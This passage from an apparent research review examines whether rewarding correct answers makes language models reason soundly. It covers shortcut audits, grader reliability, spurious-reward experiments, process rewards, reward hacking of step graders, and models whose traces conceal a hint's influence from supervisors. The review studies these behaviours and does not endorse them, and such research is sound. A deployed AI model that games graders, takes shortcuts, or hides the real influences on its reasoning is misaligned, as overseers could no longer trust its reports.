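| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 7% | 14% |

For three of the stronger models, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, shortcuts succeeded about as often as the models' other solutions. This matters for the theorem of Wen and colleagues, in which outcome rewards favour sound reasoning because it succeeds more often. The other solutions include failed attempts at a genuine derivation, so fully sound solutions must succeed more often than the table shows. But training also reinforces the choice to attempt a derivation, and a failed attempt gets no reward. On problems this hard, an outcome reward may therefore do little to discourage shortcuts. However, the figures are averages over many problems, while GRPO compares solutions to the same problem.

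Some of the shortcuts flagged in this audit are sound. In one flagged solution, the model had to find six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, tested the odd numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a match proves the answer and the method is sound in the sense used here, although Ren and colleagues wanted a derivation from number theory. The rates in the table therefore include some false alarms.

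The comparison between models also isn't quite fair. The panel consisted of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, and none of them judged its own solutions. For solutions by these three models, both remaining judges had to object, while for other models two objections out of three were enough. This may partly explain Gemini's low rate.

Ren and colleagues also told the three panel models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to give up. The strictest instructions reduced the share of solutions with a shortcut from 22.3% to 6.9%, but accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models gave up on 22.5% of the problems. The share of problems with a correct answer and no shortcut fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. It should have risen if the models could have derived the answers they had been guessing. On competition mathematics, one version of the instructions raised this share from 51.9%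 to 56.2%, so on these easier problems a model sometimes takes a shortcut even when it could have derived the answer.

Newer models don't always take fewer shortcuts. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, each new version of GPT and Gemini took shortcuts less often than the one before, but Claude Opus 4.8 took more shortcuts than Opus 4.7 and got fewer answers right.

The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning depends heavily on how serious a flaw must be to count. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh et al., 2026) used a panel of language models to list the defects in solutions to the 2026 AIME and rate their severity. Solutions with correct answers had an average of 0.99 defects, but only 0.17 fatal ones. So at most 17% of these solutions had a fatal defect, while the share with any defect could be several times higher. The paper didn't check the severity ratings against human judgement.

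Errors in the answer key also raise the measured false-positive rate. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 with a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. A solution that matches a wrong key counts as correct even though its reasoning must be flawed somewhere, while a sound solution to the same question counts as wrong and drops out of the audit.

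### Outside mathematics

*GRACE* (2026) tested reasoning from a supplied text and called a step "unfaithful" if the text didn't support it, which is closer to what this report means by "unsound" than by "unfaithful". Of the solutions with at least one such step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This directly measures $q_0$ and is close to the 50% in the last column of the Bayes table.

The paper describes two ways a model reached the correct answer despite a flaw in its reasoning. Sometimes the model used prior knowledge instead of the text, and that knowledge happened to agree with the expected answer. In other cases it made an unsupported claim and then corrected it. A solution of the second kind may be sound by the end, so counting every solution with a bad step overstates how often correct answers rest on flawed reasoning.

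Flawed reasoning can be rare among correct answers even when a question has only two options. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to compare an original machine-learning study with a version that contained a planted flaw. Models sometimes chose correctly when the two versions came in one order but not in the other, which looks like guessing. Claude Opus 4.7 read the reasoning behind those correct choices and found that the model being tested had almost always identified the part of the study that contained the flaw, and had usually explained the flaw correctly too. Lucky guesses were evidently a small share of the correct answers on this task.

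In medicine, a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning can put the next patient at risk. *TRUST* (2026) illustrates this with an invented case in which two models calculate the same patient's risk score. Both get the correct score, 2, and recommend a drug to prevent blood clots. But one makes four errors that cancel out for this patient and wouldn't for someone with a different history. The example is not evidence of how often this happens.

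For software, the usual concern is that a wrong program passes its tests, which was possible on about a quarter of the audited programming tasks mentioned earlier. Repeated attempts increase the risk. If 2% of a model's wrong programs pass the tests for a problem it can't solve, one attempt has a 2% chance of producing a wrong program that passes, but 100 attempts have an 87% chance of producing at least one. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 coding study by Stroebl and others in which true accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, because a growing share of the accepted programs was wrong.

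### How far graders agree

Experts agree less about reasoning than about answers, as the physics pilot by Yeadon and colleagues showed. On the Omni-MATH problems in ProcessBench, the first three annotators were unanimous about 80% of the solutions they finally judged error-free, but only 48% of those they judged flawed. The annotators had reference solutions, because even people with doctoral training hesitated without them. A difference of a few percentage points between two audits may therefore come from the graders alone.

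Language models are cheaper graders, but they tend to give flawed reasoning too much credit when the final answer is correct. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) asked models to grade solutions from 0 to 3. When both the answer and the reasoning were wrong, every model gave full marks to fewer than 3% of the solutions. When the answer was right but the reasoning was invalid, the best model, Claude Fable 5, gave full marks to 16.6%, GPT-5 to 48.4% and the older o1 to 74.8%. Newer models are clearly better at catching these flawed solutions.

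The same happens with students' work. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested AI tutors on explanations that contained a misconception. The tutors detected 93.5% of the flawed explanations when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right. The paper suggests that question writers check whether any common mistake gives the correct answer, and change the numbers if so. For example, a teacher who replaced 16/64 with 12/24 would catch every student who strikes out shared digits. This would also lower $q_0$ for a model, at least for mistakes the question writer can foresee.

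Difficult proofs are even harder to grade. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), experts spent more than 500 hours checking the individual steps of 200 solutions, mostly to open-ended olympiad problems. Weak AI graders marked nearly every step as correct. *Reasoning Jury* reports that, on the same solutions, Claude Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps, although about four in five of the steps it flagged were wrong. A panel of three copies of a weaker open model did better than Opus alone.

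A grader can also be too strict. In Mang and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 295 of the 304 solutions that people had judged flawed, but it also rejected 93 of the 555 that people had accepted. It would have reported a false-positive rate of 45%, compared with the 35% that people found. Mang and colleagues conclude that Gemini made very few false accusations, which seems inconsistent with these counts.

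These two kinds of error can be combined in one formula. If a share $t$ of correct answers is truly flawed, and the grader flags a share $h$ of the flawed solutions and a share $f$ of the sound ones, then

$$\text{reported rate} = t\,h + (1-t)\,f$$

Ren and colleagues compared their panel with human experts on about 300 solutions. The panel flagged 61% of the solutions that the experts considered shortcuts and 17% of those they didn't. Because the panel missed more shortcuts than it falsely reported, Ren and colleagues call all their rates lower bounds. Given these error rates, that holds only if the true rate is above about 30%. At a true rate of 10%, the panel would report 21%, because clean solutions would outnumber shortcuts nine to one. The 21% reported for GPT-5.5 could therefore mean that only about one correct answer in ten used a shortcut.

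The panel's error rates probably differ between models and subjects, since it flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems. To correct each model's figure, people would have to label a sample of that model's correct answers.

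## Experiments that train on answers alone

Audits of finished models can't show whether training on answers improved the reasoning or made it worse, so researchers have to measure the reasoning before and after training. Each training run is then like one trial in the meta-analytic approach. Several teams have run such experiments since 2025, and reasoning improved in some and got worse in others.

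### A 32-billion-parameter model before and after RLVR

Wen and colleagues tested their theorem's prediction that outcome rewards favour sound traces by comparing Qwen2.5-32B, which had only learned to predict text, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on mathematics problems. Earlier studies had compared such pairs by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gets the right answer. The RLVR-trained model usually did better with one attempt, but the original model caught up when both had many attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only helps a model find solutions it could already produce.

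Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes were lucky. Their alternative measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the reasoning trace and the answer are correct. If $D$ out of $G$ attempts meet this standard, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

Suppose 16 attempts include four right answers, only one of which has sound reasoning. Pass@4 is then 73% and CoT-Pass@4 is 25%.

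On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model had a higher CoT-Pass@K than the original model for every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially large on the 2025 problems, which the original model couldn't have seen in training. CoT-Pass@K excludes solutions like one the original model gave to a 2024 geometry problem. The model used a wrong formula for volume, entered wrong lengths in a matrix and reasoned in circles, but still gave the correct answer, 104.

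At large K, the two models had similar accuracy but differed in how often they could find a sound solution. Accuracy therefore did not reflect an improvement in reasoning, much as superoxide production did not reflect the benefit of interferon gamma.

The improvement was less clear on MATH-500 and a set of AMC problems, where the original model found sound solutions within a few attempts. The trained model did no better on a set with many physics questions. Its training had covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

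Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when the reasoning changed. The share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first training steps, both on easy problems and on those the original model had failed in all 64 attempts. This violates the Prentice criterion, but in a harmless way. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy problems correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of those correct solutions still had flawed reasoning.

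#### The reliability of the judge

DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, graded each trace three times, and the trained model stayed ahead even when all three verdicts had to be favourable. Wen and colleagues argue that repeated grading makes false acceptances exponentially rarer. For example, a judge that accepts 20% of flawed traces would accept only 0.8% of them three times in a row. But that calculation assumes independent errors, and a model is likely to miss the same flaw each time it reads the same trace. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites evidence that even nine different leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones.

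Some of the judge's errors probably worked against the result. Suppose the original model gets 20 right answers in 1,024 attempts, all with flawed reasoning, and the judge has a 10% chance of accepting each one. There is an 88% chance that the judge accepts at least one, in which case the original model gets credit for a sound solution it never found.

It would be a more serious problem if the judge were more lenient with the trained model than with the original. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that caught 68% of incorrect responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. A similar weakness in the eight-billion-parameter judge would exaggerate the gap. Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand, but mostly on flawed solutions by the original model. Having people grade a random sample of the solutions the judge accepted from the trained model would be more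 informative.

### Forty tasks and two measures of reasoning

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran many more experiments on smaller models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers can be checked automatically. The tasks included rotating a matrix, sorting words and solving small sudokus. Each run used GRPO with 20,000 examples and an outcome reward.

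The first measure, causal importance of reasoning, tests whether the model's answer depends on its trace. Yu and colleagues cut the trace off after the first $k$ tokens and make the model answer immediately. They record $p_k$, the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full trace of $n$ tokens, and compare it with the probability $p_n$ after the full trace:

$$\text{causal importance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_n)$$

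JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for equal probabilities to 1 for a change from 0% to 100%. If the probability of the final answer is 10% for the first half of the trace and 90% from then on, the score is about 0.27. If the probability is 90% throughout, the score is 0, because the trace didn't change the probability.

A faithful trace should influence the answer, so a score near zero is a warning sign. But a model might work out the answer in the first tenth of its trace and spend the rest checking it. The score would then be about 0.05, even though the answer depended on the reasoning.

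The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning, tests whether another reader can get the answer from the trace. Yu and colleagues delete the final answer wherever it appears and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow the remaining steps, once with the original question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if both attempts lead to the same answer and 0 otherwise.

Sufficiency in this sense differs from soundness. A trace that strikes out the sixes in 16/64 leads to 1/4 with or without the question, so it can score 1 despite the invalid method. A trace consisting only of the instruction to divide both numbers by 16 is sound but scores 0, because nobody can follow it without knowing the numbers.

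Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks during training and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. On a matrix task, for instance, the traces shrank to vague plans while accuracy rose. Another small model, Llama 3.2-3B, was an extreme case. By the end of its training on a number puzzle, it was writing "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model on the same tasks without letting it reason first. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, this version was on average about 5 points more accurate than the one that reasoned first, but on the other tasks it was about 18 points less accurate. The model evidently didn't need its written reasoning on the first group of tasks, so an outcome reward would do little to favour sound traces there.

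#### The tasks as trials

Having 40 tasks also makes it possible to check whether the tasks with larger gains in accuracy had larger gains in the other two measures. The next table shows rank correlations, which compare the order of the tasks on each measure. Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

| Size of model | Accuracy and sufficiency | Accuracy and causal importance |
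|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 3 billion | 0.57 | 0.17 (not significant) |
| 7 billion | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.22 (not significant) |

For the three-billion-parameter model, squaring the correlation with sufficiency gives 0.32, a rough counterpart of the trial-level R-squared. With 40 tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.3 to 0.75, so the squared value could be from 0.1 to nearly 0.6. The correlation of 0.17 with causal importance does not rule out a relationship, since its interval extends to about 0.46.

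Accuracy gains of more than 50 points reliably came with gains in both measures. Sufficiency fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller accuracy gains. This looks like a surrogate threshold effect, but Yu and colleagues chose the cut-off by inspecting the results rather than deriving it from a prediction interval. A 50-point threshold would also be little use to a developer whose new recipe improves accuracy by two points.

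A deeper problem with treating these tasks as trials is that all 40 runs for a given model used the same recipe, while a developer wants to compare different recipes on the same tasks. It is like testing one drug on 40 diseases to predict how the next drug will affect one of them. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect which tasks need written reasoning. Each task also usually had only one run, so some of the variation comes from chance differences between runs.

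Sufficiency generally rose in the seven-billion-parameter model, even though accuracy gains barely predicted changes in sufficiency. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

### Mazes in which a program can check the trace

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided the need for a judge by choosing a task with a precise standard for valid steps. They trained small models from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example included a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm, listing in order the squares it considered. The models learned to write such a log before giving a path. A program replayed each log and rejected it if any step broke the algorithm's rules or the log led to a different path from the one the model gave.

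One model learned from mazes without loops and another from cave-like grids with many loops. Both then received further training with GRPO. The last column of the table, the product of the other two, gives the share of all problems with both a correct path and a valid trace.

| Model, tested on its own kind of maze | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct path and valid trace |
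|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% | 77.6% → 88.0% |
| Caves | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% | 45.6% → 38.7% |

The cave model is a real example of the surrogate paradox. Its accuracy rose by 33 points while the share of problems it solved with valid reasoning fell by 7. Accuracy also rose and that share also fell on each of the other four kinds of maze in the test. On caves, the share was 53.8% halfway through training, so it rose before it fell, as in the three-group example with shortcuts. Measurements at three points can't show that shortcuts caused this, but a team that stopped checking traces halfway through would have missed the decline.

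The difference between the two models may come from the number of correct answers each problem has. A loop-free maze has only one direct route to the goal, but a cave usually has several, so a model is more likely to find one without a valid search. The cave model also started with more invalid traces for training to reinforce. Valmeekam and colleagues did not test either explanation.

#### Training on the wrong traces

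In another experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues paired each training maze with the search log of a different maze. On loop-free mazes, the model found a correct path 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for a model trained on the right logs and 10.0% for one trained without logs. GRPO then raised the figure to 99.5%, but the model still never wrote a valid trace, since there were none to reinforce. *Position* (2025) similarly reports that models trained on incorrect traces outperformed those trained on correct ones in question answering.

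Irrelevant traces don't help on every task. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), two of whom had also worked on the maze study, trained small models on artificial arithmetic word problems whose steps a program can check. On the longest problems in the training range, with 15 operations, a model trained on valid traces scored 98.8%, a model trained without traces scored 24.7%, and a model trained on traces from other problems scored 19.9%.

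Scrambling the words in the first 10% of each trace's sentences did almost no harm, even though the checker rejected every trace the resulting model wrote. The scrambled text still contained the right numbers and names, so the model may have used them. An invalid trace can therefore contribute to the answer.

Puduppully and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, but one of their results shows that a surrogate that works on familiar problems can be much less reliable on longer ones. For the model trained only on valid traces, 0.5% of right answers had invalid traces at 15 operations, compared with 31.6% at 23 operations, which was beyond anything in its training. The checker rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if that quantity happens to have the right value, but it was equally strict at both lengths, so strictness alone doesn't explain the increase.

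### Accuracy gains from random and incorrect rewards

Accuracy can rise during RLVR even when the reward carries no useful information about correctness, so a rise does not show that the reward taught the model to solve problems better. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards, starting from a MATH-500 score of 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points, rewarding answers by coin toss raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong one raised it by 24.1.

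The coin toss served as a placebo, and in this experiment it produced almost three quarters of the effect. The starting score may have been too low, though. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the work, notes that other evaluations put it at 64.3%. From that baseline, the coin toss added only 6.5 points and correct rewards added 14.2. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and also concluded that the starting score was probably an underestimate, because the prompt format didn't suit the untrained model. Part of the apparent gain may therefore have come from the model getting used to the format.

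Shao and colleagues noticed that the model often wrote code in its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, and those without it 28.0%. During training, the share with code rose from 65% to about 90%. If the accuracy of each kind of solution had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, so something else must have improved too.

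One possible explanation, which *Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes, is that the model had already seen many MATH-500 problems and training made it more likely to recall the answers. On the 2025 AIME, which was too recent for the model to have seen, rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes changes inside the network that fit this explanation. Another possible explanation, from the later conference version of *Spurious Rewards*, is that the training method, GRPO, limits the size of each update in a way that tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites other experiments in which random rewards didn't consistently help and sometimes did harm.

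The effect of random or incorrect rewards depends heavily on the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, such rewards did little for most Llama and OLMo models and made some worse. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found that the same model can also respond differently at different stages of training. They took one copy of OLMo-2 from the end of its general training and another from slightly later, after its developers had switched to selected high-quality text. They then trained both copies on identical solutions with identical random rewards. When the later copy had written the solutions, the earlier copy gained an average of 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. The problems were newly generated, so memorised answers can't be the whole explanation.

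Results varied widely from run to run. With solutions written by the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but its best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. A team that trained only once could easily mistake such a gain for the effect of a good reward.

These experiments show that an accuracy gain is weak evidence that the reward selected better reasoning. They don't show that random rewards damage reasoning, because none of them measured whether the reasoning was sound. Comparing a training run with a second one that uses random rewards would show how much of the accuracy gain depends on rewarding correct answers.

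### Whether a model mentions the hints it uses

To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a note suggesting one of the options. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning trace mentions it. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applied this kind of test to models trained by reinforcement learning. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the 10,276 cases in which it had influenced them. The rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and also depended on the grading method, which changed one model's rate by 9 points.

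The 12 models differ in much more than their rewards, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) comes closer. It followed models through training on mathematics problems without hints, then tested them with misleading hints. Under ordinary RLVR, the models became less likely to reveal a hint's influence. Under a modified training method, disclosure stayed stable, although the models followed the hints about as often. *RFEval* (2026) compared models with different kinds of training and also found signs that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful.

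A trace can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) gives examples in which the hint changed the reasoning steps. In one, the model skipped options it had considered without the hint and went on to the suggested answer. The written steps may still have led to the answer, so disclosure rates can understate faithfulness. But a supervisor reading such a trace would not learn that the hint had influenced the model.

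### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues' two measures tracked accuracy differently even for the same model on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues' judge was supposed to reject invalid steps, which neither of Yu's measures does. The hint tests measure faithfulness, which could decline even if the written steps remained valid.

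The choice of tasks probably explains more of the apparent conflict between Wen and Yu. Wen found clear improvements on hard competition problems, and Yu's measures also rose on the hardest MATH problems. They fell mainly on puzzles where accuracy rose less, some of which the model could solve just as well without writing anything first.

The effect of model size is harder to isolate. Yu and colleagues chose tasks that were moderately difficult for the three-billion-parameter model, so the larger model started with less room to improve. Wen's 32-billion-parameter model differed from Yu's models in training recipe and problems as well as size. The two maze models had the same size, reward and standard for a valid trace, yet training changed their soundness in opposite directions.

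Before treating correct answers as evidence of sound reasoning, a developer can train a second copy of the model to answer without reasoning. If the copy is just as accurate, accuracy is little evidence that the original model's traces are sound. If the copy is much less accurate, the model needs to write something before answering, but that text may still be unsound, as it was for the model trained on the wrong search logs.

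## Experiments that also reward the reasoning steps

A developer who doubts that training on answers will improve the reasoning can reward the reasoning directly. To test whether this helps, researchers train copies of the same model on the same problems and change only the reward. These comparisons are rarely perfectly fair, because whoever grades the steps usually uses knowledge that isn't in the answer key.

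### School word problems in 2022

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K word problems. In the outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a program discarded those with wrong answers, and the model trained on the rest. In the simplest process-based method, the model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people.

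The team also trained two reward models, networks that score solutions. One learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. The other learned from 1,560 of the model's solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake. The team could use either reward model to choose among 96 solutions to a test problem or to replace the answer key during training.

Annotators then read 200 solutions with right answers from each version of the model. The last column below follows from the two before it.

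| What the model trained on | What chose the final solution | Wrong answers | False positives among right answers | Right answer and no wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% | 61% |
| Worked solutions | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% | 69% |
| Worked solutions, then answers | majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% | 70% |
| Answers | answer-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% | 73% |
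| Scores from the answer-trained reward model | answer-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% | 81% |
| Worked solutions, then scores from the answer-trained reward model | answer-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% | 84% |
| Worked solutions, then scores from the step-trained reward model | step-trained reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% | 84% |

The models in the first two rows got almost the same share of answers right, but the one trained on answers had many more false positives. In one problem, that model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It correctly found that he uses six a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and doubled that to get the right answer, 12.

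The false-positive rates are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The 19.8% rate would be 7.9% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 31.7% if one objection were enough.

Surprisingly, the reward model trained only on answers matched the human labels for individual steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally. Training on this reward model's scores instead of the answer key cut false positives from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any human grading of steps.

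In school mathematics, a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer, so final answers are a good guide to which steps are wrong. A developer can't count on this in other domains. On a question with two options, a bad argument can easily end in the right answer, so many bad arguments would be labelled as successes in the reward model's training data.

### 800,000 graded steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems from MATH and models built on GPT-4. Labellers graded about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first wrong step in each. Given many solutions to each of 500 test problems, a reward model trained on these labels picked a solution with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from exams too recent to be in GPT-4's training data, it did so 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained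 on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the team also ran a smaller and fairer comparison. The large step-trained model replaced the human labellers and graded one set of solutions in two ways, marking either where the first error was or only whether the solution contained an error. A program produced a third kind of label by checking the final answers.

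Small reward models learned most when trained on the location of the error, less when trained on whether the solution contained an error, and least when trained on whether the final answer was correct. Labeling whether a solution contained an error worked better than grading the final answer because it doesn't count false positives, which reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, as successes. Locating the error helped further because marking a long solution as wrong doesn't identify which step was wrong. Grading steps can therefore help even on problems where false positives are rare.

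Lightman and colleagues give evidence that step labels help to find right answers, but not that the reasoning became sounder. They didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They also graded the chosen solutions by their final answers and reported no false-positive rates.

### Rubrics against miracle steps

*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* comes closer to the comparison a developer would want. Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a four-billion-parameter model on the same 9,000 problems for 200 steps. One copy earned a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The other earned a score from a small reward model, which compared each solution with a list of requirements that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for that problem. A typical requirement was to prove a pattern for all cases instead of testing a few.

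| | Answer reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer in 1,024 attempts | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| AIME 2024 problems with a right answer that Gemini also judged sound | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Miracle steps (sudden jumps to the right answer) | 175 | 50 |
| Neglected preconditions | 232 | 113 |
| Unverified assumptions | 213 | 167 |
| Errors that didn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

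Miracle steps fell by 71%. The errors in the last row became more common, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed, which left more room for small slips. That seems a good trade, since a slip is much easier to repair than a missing argument. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the rise from 26.7% to 62.6% means about 11 more problems solved.

Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the reward model's training examples, and judged the final results, so a model that had only learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly would also have done well. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini's verdicts with human ones and found no sign that Gemini favoured the rubric-trained model.

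A more serious difficulty is that the rubrics contained knowledge from a much stronger model, while the answer key contained only answers. Some of the improvement may have come from that knowledge and not from grading the reasoning. To separate the two, the team would have had to let Gemini grade solutions without rubrics. They estimated that grading every step this way would take about 200 calls to Gemini per problem instead of one, and they couldn't afford it.

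### Traces that another reader can follow

Yu and colleagues had found that outcome rewards often left reasoning traces vague or unnecessary, and they tried two remedies that required fewer resources. They started with eight puzzles on which sufficiency and causal importance had both ended near zero. Before the usual training on answers, they fine-tuned the model on a few explanations by o3-mini, a stronger model, with the final answers left out.

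Without these examples, sufficiency fell below 0.1 during training. With two or eight examples it ended at around 0.45 to 0.5, and with 512 at about 0.75. Causal importance rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4 with the larger sets. Accuracy rose from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. This fits the theorems of Barzilai and Ran-Milo, in which training on answers can strengthen good steps only if the model already produces some.

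The other remedy needed no examples. Yu and colleagues added one of their two measures to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} + \alpha \times \text{sufficiency} \qquad\text{or}\qquad r = r_{\text{answer}} + \beta \times \text{causal importance}$$

With $\alpha$ or $\beta$ set to 1, accuracy stayed level, the rewarded measure rose, and the other measure generally rose too. A model could inflate its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement remained when the team removed any restatement of the question and scored the traces again.

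Yu's remedies made the traces more informative and the answers more dependent on them. Neither measure tests validity, though, so the steps may not have become more valid.

### Mixing the two rewards

Rewarding both the final answer and the reasoning steps might combine the reliability of an answer key with the detail of step grading. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, tested several such mixtures on a model with only half a billion parameters. Their process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in a reference solution, with a penalty for writing far more steps than the reference. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, but checked whether the reasoning traces were valid on only 45 of them, and only for some versions.

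| Reward | Accuracy | Valid traces |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.1% | 56% |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the highest accuracy but the fewest valid traces. The model trained this way wrote long, repetitive solutions that often contradicted themselves. Giving the answer a small weight in the reward lowered accuracy slightly but produced far more valid traces. Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that steps-only training made the steps more valid, but their figures contradict this.

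The result makes sense because the reward checked calculations one at a time, so a solution could earn a high score even if its calculations didn't form an argument. However, each version had only one training run, and the difference between 60% and 40% is nine solutions, which could be luck.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses is better, a task where a random guess is right half the time. They rewarded one version for choosing the response that people preferred. For the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well the model's reasons matched those of a human expert, instead of adding the two.

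During training, both versions learned to choose the preferred response about equally well, so training accuracy alone would not have distinguished them. The overlap with the experts' reasons fell from 25% to 21% under the answer-only reward and rose to 37% under the combined one. Reasons that praised the winner without comparing it with the loser rose from 18% to 62% of the total under the answer-only reward and almost disappeared under the combined one.

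The difference did show up on new tasks. The smaller model averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks of judging ability with the combined reward and 76.8% with the answer-only reward. Better reasons apparently helped the model judge unfamiliar cases, though reasons that match a human expert's aren't necessarily sound.

Wang and colleagues also tried rewarding the reasons alone. The model then gave verdicts that didn't agree with its reasons, because it wasn't rewarded for correct verdicts.

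With multiplication, sound reasoning can earn a higher average reward than shortcuts without the developer having to choose the size of a bonus. In the three-group example from the theorems, sound traces are right 90% of the time and shortcuts 95%. If a judge accepts 90% of the sound traces and 60% of the shortcuts, the average rewards are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. Sound traces keep the higher average as long as the judge accepts fewer than about 85% of each kind of shortcut. If it accepts 90% of one kind, training will favour that kind over sound reasoning.

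### The case against grading steps

DeepSeek tried process rewards while developing R1 and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts the team's reasons. Defining a single step in general reasoning is hard, and so is deciding whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that grades the steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the team would have to keep retraining it.

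Defining a step is fairly easy in school mathematics, where Lightman and colleagues had the model put each step on its own line. It is harder in the long traces of a reasoning model, which may try an idea, notice that it fails and start again. Penalising every wrong step would discourage the model from trying ideas that might not work, but exempting abandoned steps requires the grader to work out which ones the final argument still relies on.

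Human grading is also expensive. Lightman's labellers graded about 11 steps per solution. At that rate, the five million solutions in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would have needed more than 50 million labels. Developers therefore use models as graders, which brings back the risk that the trained model will fool the grader. Checking mathematics answers against an answer key is much less vulnerable to this, although a model can still reach the listed answer by a shortcut.

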